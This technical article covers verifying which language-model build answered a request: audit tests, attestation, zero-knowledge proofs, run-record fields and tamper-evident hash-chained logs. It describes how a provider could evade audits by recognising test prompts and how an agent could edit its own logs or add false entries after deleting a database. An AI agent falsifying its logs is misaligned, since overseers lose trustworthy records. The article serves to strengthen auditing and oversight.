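The recorded host should be the company whose servers answered the request, not an aggregator such as OpenRouter that passed it on. Anthropic's 2025 faults show why this matters even when hosts run the same weights from the same developer. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* concludes that a second host is a useful backup because it fails in different ways.

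Recording the region helps because a provider's data centres may have different hardware or receive updates at different times. Anthropic uses three kinds of processor to get enough capacity in different parts of the world. The region won't identify the processor, but it leaves the provider fewer server groups to search.

Logged times need a time zone so that they can be compared with incident reports. In its first notice about the faults of August 2025, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had been affected from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. A log entry that reads "25 August, 18:00" falls half an hour before this period if the clock was set to London time, but well inside it if the clock was on New York time. The end of an incident also depends on the host. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, marked the incident as resolved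 on 17 September, but the postmortem gives 18 September for the end of the repair on Bedrock.

Status pages may also contain too little detail to be useful on their own. When OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) opened on 27 October, it listed a time and three affected interfaces, but no cause. "Degraded performance" could mean slow answers, failed requests or worse answers. A customer who had saved a few request IDs from that morning could at least ask OpenAI about them.

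A request ID points to one entry in the provider's logs, which is far more precise than a time and a region. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command so that when a user chose to report a conversation, engineers could trace it to the exact hardware that had run it. Under privacy rules like Anthropic's, engineers may not be allowed to open an unreported conversation, so a customer who suspects a fault should report the conversation as well as keep the ID.

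## How outsiders can check which model answered

A request ID helps only if the provider looks it up and reports the result truthfully. Outsiders can gather their own evidence by sending prompts to a service and testing whether the answers fit the model it advertises, which needs no permission and costs little. They can also ask the provider to attach a proof to each answer. Such a proof is much stronger evidence, but getting it depends on the provider's cooperation.

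### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor who has a trusted copy of a model can send the same prompts to the copy and to a hosted service. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, because both draw their tokens at random. The auditor therefore needs a two-sample test, which checks whether the two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. It measures the distance between the two sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

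MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

Here *x* and *x*′ are two of the copy's answers to a prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two of the service's answers to the same prompt, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers match about as often between the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

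Suppose the copy answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The two answers in each set match in two positions. Between the sets, the four possible pairs match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

A permutation test shows whether 3 is unusually large. The auditor pools the four answers, divides them into two new pairs and computes the MMD again. If the service runs the same model as the copy, the real division should give a typical value, because it makes no difference which answer came from where. There are only three ways to divide four answers into two pairs, and they give 3, 0 and −3. The real division gives the largest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show that the models differ. A real audit uses hundreds of answers and many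 random divisions.

Gao and colleagues tested for model changes using 25 prompts that each asked a model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. When they quantised or watermarked a model (a watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text), the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

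In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each is one model offered by one host) from nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed that their co-author Liang had co-founded Together AI, and said they had not shared the results with any provider before publication.

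A failed test doesn't show that a host used the wrong model, since a quantised build or a fault in the serving stack can also change the answers. A pass is weak evidence too, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. This finding is hard to reconcile with the test's original results, which included models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

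Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the test's accuracy on six endpoints they set up themselves. Three ran the advertised model and three secretly ran another. The test missed 18.7% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged the endpoints running the advertised model 4.7% of the time. LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a few fixed questions, had lower error rates of 5% and 3%, respectively.

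Zhang and colleagues then examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. They tested eight models at three of the services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed the LLMmap check. If all 24 had served the advertised model, the check's 3% false alarm rate would have produced about one failure. At two resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5's looked most like those of GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model.

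Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. LLMmap is designed to ignore small differences between versions of a model, so a match shows at most which model an endpoint runs.

### Cheap probes that detect a change

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, but this requires frequent checks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that running Gao's test every hour would cost $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method.

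It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from request to request because of rounding, so the method averages them over several requests. It then compares two periods with the statistic

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later period. A permutation test then shows whether *S* is larger than chance would explain.

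Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured the probability that a changed model gets a higher *S* than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's test, and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The suspicions are plausible, but the companies confirmed none of them. The method also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned.

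Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log-probabilities. Their method uses prompts for which the two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. If *d* is the difference between the scores the model gives the two tokens and *T* is the temperature, the model chooses the first of them with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

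With a perfect tie, *d* is 0 and *p* is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights raises *d* to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a service that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

To find tied prompts, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five tied prompts, and later checks the service by sending each one three more times. The method uses several prompts because an evenly tied prompt gives the same token three times by chance in a quarter of checks. If the prompts behave independently, all five do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

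This method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In a live trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, it detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, which occurred on 29 January 2026 when the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B Instruct to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. In a wider search, the team found tied prompts for up to 78% of 131 endpoints. The team left out expensive endpoints, so the success rate may differ for the leading commercial models.

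Neither method shows whether the weights or the serving stack changed. A change may also break the ties, and the auditor must then find new prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need new prompts because it sends the same fixed set to every model.

### Providers that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the service treats an auditor like any other customer. A provider that secretly runs a cheaper model to save money has a reason to treat auditors differently. Cai and colleagues found several tactics that let such a provider avoid detection.

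Outsiders may not be able to tell when a provider has substituted a quantised version of a model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the text of original models from that of quantised ones, but these were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model its name doesn't help much either, because the provider can use the system prompt to tell it to give a different one.

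The provider can also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of a quantised version, Gao's test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Accidental substitution can be just as hard to detect, as it was with Anthropic's routing error in August 2025.

The most effective way for a provider to hide a substitution is to recognise the auditor's prompts. It can compare incoming prompts with a list of known benchmark questions, send any that match to the advertised model, and send the rest to a cheaper one. All the answers the auditor collects then come from the advertised model, so neither more answers nor a better statistic would reveal the substitution. Recognition can be imperfect and still work. If the provider recognises 90% of the test prompts, only 10% of the auditor's answers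 come from the cheaper model, which is half the level of substitution at which Gao's test had already failed.

Providers can recognise cheap probes particularly easily, because few customers send the letter "x" every hour. They can also make these probes more expensive, even unintentionally. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token probes there. There is no evidence that OpenAI made the change because of auditors.

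An auditor can respond by making the tests look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that uses natural prompts. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor sends each prompt to the service once and compares the answer with about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The auditor therefore needs the weights, which rules out proprietary models. The evaluation also did not include a provider that knew how the test worked and tried to evade it.

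An auditor can check a proprietary model cheaply if they trust the developer's own service and suspect only a reseller. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models strongly favour some options when choosing "at random", and the favoured options differ between models. The auditor sends each prompt to the reseller 50 times and compares the answers with a stored set from the official service. For the four models in the cost analysis, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Collecting the official answers cost at most 96 cents more, and the auditor can reuse them.

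A reseller that recognises the five prompts can pass the check by forwarding them to the real model. An honest reseller can fail it by changing the system prompt or the settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a similar audit flagged 78% of cases in which a different model answered, but also 61% of cases in which the same model answered with a different reasoning effort. It flagged only 8% of cases with a small change in temperature.

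These weaknesses matter less when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. A provider that loads the wrong weights by mistake, or doesn't know its software has a bug, has no reason to treat test prompts differently. Black-box tests are therefore better at catching large accidental changes than deliberate deception.

### Attested answers

A provider can give customers direct evidence of what ran by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to their memory, so a language model can run inside the environment.

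The procedure below combines designs from Cai and colleagues, *Attestable Audit* (2026) and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes its kernel and startup files. Engineers call this a measured boot, and the resulting hash the measurement.
2. One of the startup programs checks the contents of the disk against a known hash. The measurement covers this program and the hash it expects, so it indirectly covers the operating system and the inference server on the disk as well.
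3. The inference server computes a digest of the weights when it loads them. It also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the weights digest, the server's public key and a random number chosen by the customer. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
5. For each request, the server uses its private key to sign the weights digest together with hashes of the system prompt, the input and the answer.

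The customer first checks the processor's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with the expected value for the published server software, and the weights digest with the expected digest. Finally, the customer uses the public key in the report to verify the signature on the answer. If everything matches, a known program loaded the expected weights and produced this answer to this prompt.

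The weights can stay secret, since the customer sees only their digest. For a proprietary model, the customer can at least confirm that a name always refers to the same digest. *Attestable Audit* describes a testing program that runs a benchmark on the weights inside protected hardware and issues a signed certificate linking the score to the digest. A customer could then check that the build that answered had passed a safety test, without relying on the provider's word.

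Protection appears to reduce speed only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. The slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many GPUs. Cai and colleagues saw adoption by providers as the main obstacle.

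Customers still have to trust that the manufacturer designed the processor securely and protected its signing keys. They also have to trust the server software, because it computes the weights digest. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is harmless. Somebody has to audit the source code and confirm that it compiles to exactly the measured program. Customers also need reliable software to check the report.

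A provider without this hardware could still sign its answers. *AEX* (2026) describes a receipt in which a trusted party signs the link between a request and its output. An intermediary that alters the request or the answer can sign its change, so the customer can follow the whole chain. Such a receipt does not prove which weights the provider used, but if it also names the build, the provider cannot later deny having named it.

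### Activation commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation relies on special hardware, but a provider can also prove which model it ran by recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate values computed for each token. In the method described in *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider's software picks out the largest activations while the model writes its answer and stores their positions and values in a compact code. The provider sends this code, called a commitment, with the answer.

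A verifier who has the weights runs the prompt and the answer through a separate copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the commitment. Different GPUs round differently, so the activations will not match exactly, and the method accepts differences below set thresholds. A build very close to the right one might therefore also pass.

Checking is much faster than generating, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the organisers used this method to train a model with help from computers they did not control. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and the organisers could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample. If a contributor cheats on 10% of batches and the verifier checks 1% of batches at random, each batch has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheat. Over 10,000 batches,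 the chance of escaping detection is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

Customers of proprietary models cannot check the commitment themselves, because they don't have the weights. They would have to send it to an auditor who has access to the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a customer check which model answered without seeing its weights or trusting the hardware. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights once, which identifies them much as a digest does. With each answer, it supplies a proof that it used those weights to compute the answer, and the customer verifies the proof against the commitment.

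Making the proof is slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, although checking the proof takes 2.4 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system took about 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a far smaller model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text. That test used an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

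Proving times have fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for Qwen2.5 32B. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. With 32 billion parameters, a proof takes 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. At that rate, proving an agent task that processes 10 million tokens would take two or three days on one GPU.

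Sable's proofs also do not hide the weights, so a company with a secret model could not use them as they are. *Sable* cites FlashProve, which hides the weights and uses similar computing resources per active parameter on a much larger model. That figure is for a context of 1,024 tokens, while coding agents often work with hundreds of thousands.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computing resources that proofs need by dividing up the work. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which reduces the memory needed at any one time, but Wang has described it only for models about the size of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking only the values along a path through the network. The provider can commit to all the values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer can check the path in about 12 milliseconds.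 This spot check could miss a fault elsewhere in the network.

### A dispute about one past request

Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer database. The company had pinned a snapshot and claims that the provider ran a different model that day, but the provider denies it. The table shows how far each method could settle the dispute.

| Method | What it requires | Typical cost | Could it settle the dispute? |
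|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy or reference service | Under $1 per audit | No |
| Change-detection probes | Regular checks before and after the incident | $0.14 to $2.20 a year | No, but they could show that the service changed around that date |
| Signed receipt without attestation | The provider's signature on the answer | Probably very low | Only what the provider claimed to run |
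| Attested answer | Protected hardware and auditable server software | About 3% of throughput on a busy server, for a small model | Yes, if both sides trust the hardware and software |
| Activation commitment | A verifier with the weights | Up to 100 times less time than generating the answer | Yes, unless the suspected build is too similar to tell apart |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof for that particular answer | 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model, without hiding the weights | Yes, if both sides accept the commitment to the weights |

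Statistical tests measure how a service behaves over a period, so they cannot settle a dispute about a single request. Even if an audit on the day of the incident showed that the provider had misrouted no more than 1% of requests, the provider could still have misrouted about five of an agent's 500 requests, including the one that led to the deletion. A failed audit would not prove the company's case either, because the expected build might still have answered that request.

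In earlier research, classifiers could tell with about 98% accuracy which of several different models had written a text. A long answer could therefore support a claim that the provider had used an entirely different model. It would be little help in detecting a quantised version of the right model, since Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not tell quantised versions from the originals.

An attested answer, a commitment or a proof can link a single request to a build only if the provider created it when the model ran and somebody kept it. If the provider repeats the request after the incident and signs the new answer, the signature proves only which build produced that new answer. All three records cover only the model's output, so they can show that a particular build wrote the command that deleted the database, but the company needs its scaffold's log to show that the agent ran it.

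## What to record for each run, and how to keep the record and the build

A run record is the stored account of one agent run. Most of its details take almost no effort to save while the agent is running, but nobody can recover them afterwards. The table lists what to save for each model call, depending on whether the operator holds the weights or uses a hosted model.

| Field | Weights held locally | Hosted model |
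|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Tag or file path | Model name exactly as sent |
| Build | Manifest, its digest, and the digest of any adapter | Served model identifier, and a fingerprint if the service returns one |
| Serving stack | Inference software and version, or its container image digest; GPU type; KV cache format; context limit | Host, region and any version the host reports |
| Link to the server's log | The server's own entry for the call | Request ID and response ID |
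| Time | Start and end of the call, in UTC | The same |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and output limit, as sent | The same, plus the settings and token counts the service reports back |
| Scaffold | Commit, a flag for uncommitted changes, and container image digest | The same |
| Prompt | Text and digest of the system prompt and messages, as sent | The same |
| Tools | Digest of the tool definitions; each tool call with its arguments, result and any human approval | The same |
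| Caller | The agent, sub-agent or grader that made the call, and the call that started it | The same |

The record should include the same fields for sub-agents and graders as for the main agent, since each may use a different build. The prompt and tool digests allow quick comparisons. If ten thousand successful runs share one system-prompt digest and the failed run has another, the investigator knows the prompt changed and can read the two texts to see how.

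Software can save every message without creating huge logs if it stores each message once and refers to it afterwards. Saving each request in full takes far more space, because an agent resends the whole conversation every time. If each of 500 requests adds 2,000 tokens, the last request contains a million tokens, and all 500 together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 250 million. At four bytes per token, that is about a gigabyte for one run, compared with about 4 megabytes when each message is stored once. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that storing messages once, together with better compression, made the Inspect logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, and reduced those of longer tasks even more.

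### Entries that do not identify what ran

A record can have every field filled in and still not identify the model. The test harness in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) saves many of the fields above, including the exact prompt, the tool calls with their results and the harness version. However, it has an optional setting that sends one model identifier to the service and records another. This is useful because hosts have different names for the same model, but someone reading only the record cannot tell which name the service received.

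*EnvOS* (2026) tested three Claude models through a command-line agent. The agent reported its model at every step, and the reports agreed in all 82 runs. But the agent took this information from its own configuration, and the team did not save the model field of the API responses. The reports therefore show that the configuration stayed the same but cannot confirm which model answered. The team also counted 1,591 calls by Sonnet 5 to unlisted tool names, including 812 to "ListAgents". A copy of the tool definitions sent to the model would show whether the agent offered these tools or the model invented the names.

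A file path is equally unreliable. The adapter locations recorded for *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) do not identify fixed weights, according to its documentation, and some training variants shared a location. The documentation includes a SHA-256 digest of the results file, which lets readers check that the numbers have not changed, but not which adapter produced them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which trained DeepSeek-V4 models further, uses a served name, IP address and port only to reach a server. It identifies the model by a manifest stored with the weights, so several versions can run behind one name without being confused.

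*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) shows how much more an operator can record about local models than about hosted ones. For each local model, it gives the tag, the manifest digest behind the tag, the date of the lookup, and the numeric format that the running software reported, rather than the one on the model's page. For GPT-5.2, which the team used through OpenAI's API, it gives a dated model name and the two days when the team collected the answers.

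### Logging each call

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) recorded digests at the start of a comparison of local models. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically migrated them for compatibility and pointed their manifests to new weight files. The first requests ran on the old files and the rest ran on the new ones, but the report of the comparison listed only the old digests. For one of the two models, the new file was identical to the weights of the paper's own model, so from then on that model was being compared with itself.

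The team now records the digests again after each part of a test and treats the results as exploratory if the digests have changed. It also plans to record a digest with every response and to exclude responses that fail the check. Hashing a large build for every response would be too slow, so the server can hash the files when it loads them, keep the digest in memory and attach it to each response until it loads something else.

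The same team could not reproduce its own published score of 57%, and it had not kept the individual outputs. Its software recorded the scaffold's commit only at the end of the run, and that commit turned out to have been made after the run began. The software also discarded the flag for uncommitted changes, so even the right commit might not have matched the code that ran. A scaffold should save its commit and this flag when it starts, and check both again when it finishes.

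With hosted models, the equivalent mistake is to save the served identifier too late or for only some models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of hosted models over several rounds. From the second round on, it recorded the requested and served names for every call, and they always match. In the first round the client did not store the served name, so nobody can check whether they matched then. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) used the name gemini-3.1-flash-lite in runs 18 to 21 days apart and has no record of what the name resolved to either time. It did look up the version of a newer model, Gemini 3.8, but Google's service returned only "3.0".

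### A good record and a weaker one

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept a more thorough record for *DATALOGBENCH*, a benchmark published in September that asks models to write programs in Datalog, a logic programming language. They sent prompts directly to six models and also tested two coding agents. For every direct call, they stored the model identifier that the service returned. They also reported how often each identifier appeared in each run, so a change partway through would be visible.

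Their data also show why a record needs both the requested and the served model name. All 3,264 requests for deepseek-v4-flash came back labelled "deepseek-flash", a less specific name. Half of the requests turned reasoning on, and reasoning tokens appeared in all 1,632 of those responses and in none of the others, so the record also confirms that the service applied the setting.

Li and colleagues ran the coding agents in a container and recorded the digest of its image, together with the versions of Codex, Claude Code and the Datalog compiler inside it. These values are the same in all 816 agent records. But the agents' command-line programs did not report an identifier for the model served, so the record contains only the requested name. Li and colleagues say they can attribute these results to a provider and a requested model, "not to a verified build". The benchmark's highest score,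 86.8%, came from these agents, whose models are the least well identified in the benchmark. The best result from direct prompting was 75.7%.

Other operators may be able to avoid this gap. The Codex user who found a GPT-5.2 snapshot in a log had turned on detailed logging, which suggests that the identifier can be in the traffic even when the agent does not normally show it. An operator can also route the agent's requests through a gateway, a program that forwards each request and saves the response. The gateway must be able to decrypt the traffic to read the model field.

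Ariel and Laban (2026) kept a weaker record in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, which collected 4,134 answers from 18 models to people seeking advice or comfort. They list a dated build where the provider offers one, but for models called by an alias they stored only the alias and the time of the call. To find which snapshot produced an answer, a reader needs the provider's history of that alias. OpenAI's changelog gives this history for chat-latest, but dates each change only to the day. Saving the model field of each response would probably have identified most of the snapshots without any extra requests.

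### What logging tools keep by default

Few teams write their own logging software, so most records contain what common tools log by default. Such tools include Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness, which run evaluations, and MLflow, which tracks versions of AI applications. Many monitoring products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

| Tool | About the model | About the software | Main gap |
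|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Name, address, settings, fallbacks, response ID and usually request ID | Git commit, uncommitted-changes flag, package versions | No field for a weights digest |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Name, repository commit, numeric format, chat template hash | Git hash, environment, random seeds | The Git hash can be empty |
| OpenTelemetry | Requested name; served name and server address recommended | Depends on the product that uses it | A product may omit the served name |
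| MLflow | Whatever the developer enters | Application version and, if the developer adds it, Git commit | Accepts a name as vague as "gpt-4" |

Inspect keeps the most of the four. For each model call, it saves the messages, tools, settings and output, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes. It also records whether the answer came from a cache. A cached answer comes from an earlier call, and perhaps from an earlier build. But Inspect cuts the output of commands in the agent's test environment to 100 lines, so a long list of deleted files would be incomplete.

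By default, Inspect saves the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for errors, so an operator who wants every field the provider returned has to turn on full API logging. UK AISI notes that Inspect does not record request IDs in batch mode, where a provider processes many requests together at a lower price. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists a free-form metadata field, where someone running local weights can record the manifest digest.

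By default, lm-evaluation-harness saves the Git hash and details of the environment and tokenizer with its results. Such defaults can be useful. For a results file uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2025, the user had requested Llama 3.2 3B from the "main" branch, which can later point to a different commit. The harness also saved the full commit hash, so anyone can still fetch the same files if the repository keeps them. The field for the harness's own Git hash is empty, so the version of the code that computed the scores is less certain. Another set of results on Hugging Face has columns for hashes of the chat template, the system instruction and the tasks.

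OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names each recorded model call after the requested model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* lists the name of the model that generated the response as "recommended", so a product can follow the conventions without saving that name. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the recorded provider may be wrong, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format. It suggests comparing the requested model, the response model and the server address to work out which system answered. The conventions are still under development, and OpenTelemetry has moved some of the fields to a separate project, so a log should also record which version of the conventions it follows.

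MLflow's terminology can mislead an investigator. Databricks' *Version tracking and LoggedModel* uses "LoggedModel" for a version of the whole application, including its code and configuration. Its example links an application to a Git commit but identifies the language model only as "gpt-4". An investigator who finds a long, unique "model ID" in such a log has identified the application version but may still not know which snapshot of the language model it called.

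### Making changes to the log visible

A complete record is of little use if somebody can change it after an incident without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each new entry in the log gets a chain value that depends on the entry itself and on the previous chain value. For three entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, the software computes

*c*₁ = H(*e*₁), *c*₂ = H(*c*₁ | *e*₂), *c*₃ = H(*c*₂ | *e*₃),

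where H is the hash function and the bar joins two values, as in a hash tree. The table uses invented values, shortened to four characters. In the last column, somebody has changed the second entry to say that the agent only read the table of orders, and has then recomputed the chain.

| Entry | Original chain value | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call, answered by build 5ae7b310 | 91d4 | 91d4 |
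| 2. Tool call: delete the table "orders" | e07b | 5a18 |
| 3. Tool result: success | 2c6f | b3e9 |

If the forger had changed the entry and left the chain values alone, anyone who recomputed *c*₂ would have noticed the mismatch. But the forger has recomputed every later value, so the log is consistent again. To guard against this, the operator regularly sends the latest chain value to somebody outside the company, such as an auditor, or posts it in a public log. The outside copy is 2c6f, which does not match the b3e9 at the end of the forged log. Deleting the third entry would also cause a mismatch, because the shortened chain ends in e07b.

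The full chain value takes 32 bytes and does not reveal the log's contents. It protects only the entries written before the operator sent it. If the operator sends a value every ten minutes, an intruder has up to ten minutes to rewrite the newest entries. Sending values often also helps locate a change, because the change must come after the last value that still matches.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so the agent must not be able to write to the log. Many agents can run shell commands, which lets them edit a log file that belongs to the same user account. An agent could also leave old entries alone and add a new one that describes a harmless command instead of the one it ran. At least one real incident has involved falsified logs.

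A separate process, preferably on another machine, should therefore do the logging, and the agent should have no password or key to it. A gateway can record the model calls, and the program that executes the tools can record what it ran. The record should include the agent's own account of its work as one of its outputs, but not as evidence that the work happened. In Li and colleagues' container, the agents could reach the network only through a proxy that blocked everything except connections to the model service. A logging gateway there would have captured every model call.

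Logs sometimes need correcting. When a user corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and records who changed it and why. The user can also edit the log file directly, though, so this history protects against confusion but not forgery. In a chained log, a correction goes in as a new entry and the original stays in place. Tampering with an Inspect log can also cause other harm, because Inspect's retry command runs code named in the log. UK AISI advises users to retry only logs they trust.

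### Retention, privacy and zero data retention

How long to keep the record depends on how long a problem can go unnoticed. If an agent deletes a database, someone will probably notice within hours, but a security hole that an agent wrote into a program may not be found for two years. Some operators are also legally required to keep logs for a minimum period. Beyond that, it makes sense to keep the identifiers for much longer than the text.

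The identifiers, settings, times and digests for one call fit in about a kilobyte, so a company whose agents make a million calls a day would collect about 365 GB a year, which fits on a single disk. This data rarely contains personal information. The prompts, answers and tool results take more space and may contain medical records, passwords or a customer's source code. A company might keep the text for some months and the identifiers for several years, and stop deleting anything from a run as soon as somebody reports a problem with it.

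Deleting text from a hash chain would normally break the chain, so the operator stores the text separately and puts only its digest in the chained entry. Before hashing, the software should add a long random value to each text and store that value with the text. Otherwise somebody could guess a short message, such as a diagnosis, hash the guess and check it against the log. Guessing no longer works once the operator has deleted both the text and the random value.

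The provider keeps logs under its own rules, and customers with confidential data often ask it to keep less. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers after it has responded. Contracts allow different exceptions, such as for suspected misuse. This reduces what a thief or a court could obtain from the provider, but it also removes the second copy of the conversation.

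After an incident, the provider may still be able to use a request ID to find the time, deployment and build if it stores them separately, but it cannot confirm what the prompt said. The customer's log is then the only evidence of the text, and the other side in a dispute could claim that the customer altered it. Customers with zero data retention therefore have the most reason to chain their logs and send chain values outside. A provider could help by keeping a digest of each request and answer, computed with a random value that only the customer holds. It would store no readable text but could confirm a copy that the customer produced later.

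A zero-data-retention agreement covers only the provider's copy. An operator that signs one and then sends every prompt to an outside monitoring service has still given the confidential data to another company. To avoid this, the operator can keep the full text on its own servers and send the monitoring service only the identifiers and digests.

### What it takes to keep a build

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports the model, scaffold and execution settings separately and keeps the files from each run, so people can still examine the evidence and recompute scores from saved answers even if a provider withdraws the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, can also rerun the agent's program using the saved model answers and tool results. This is a good way to examine the scaffold, but asking the model a new question requires access to the model itself. Li and colleagues point out that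 their records can show that a model name now leads to a different checkpoint, but cannot restore the old one.

A digest takes 32 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 2 terabytes. If a developer saves 500 checkpoints of it during training, they take

500 × 2 TB = 1,000 TB, or one petabyte.

Checkpoints for resuming training also contain the optimiser's working values and are several times larger, but running the model doesn't require those values.

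A company that trains such models can afford to store even a petabyte. The slowest cloud archives charge roughly a dollar per terabyte per month, so a petabyte costs about $12,000 a year and a single build costs $24. A developer can also save space by storing each distinct file once. If two builds differ only in their chat template, the second then adds a few kilobytes.

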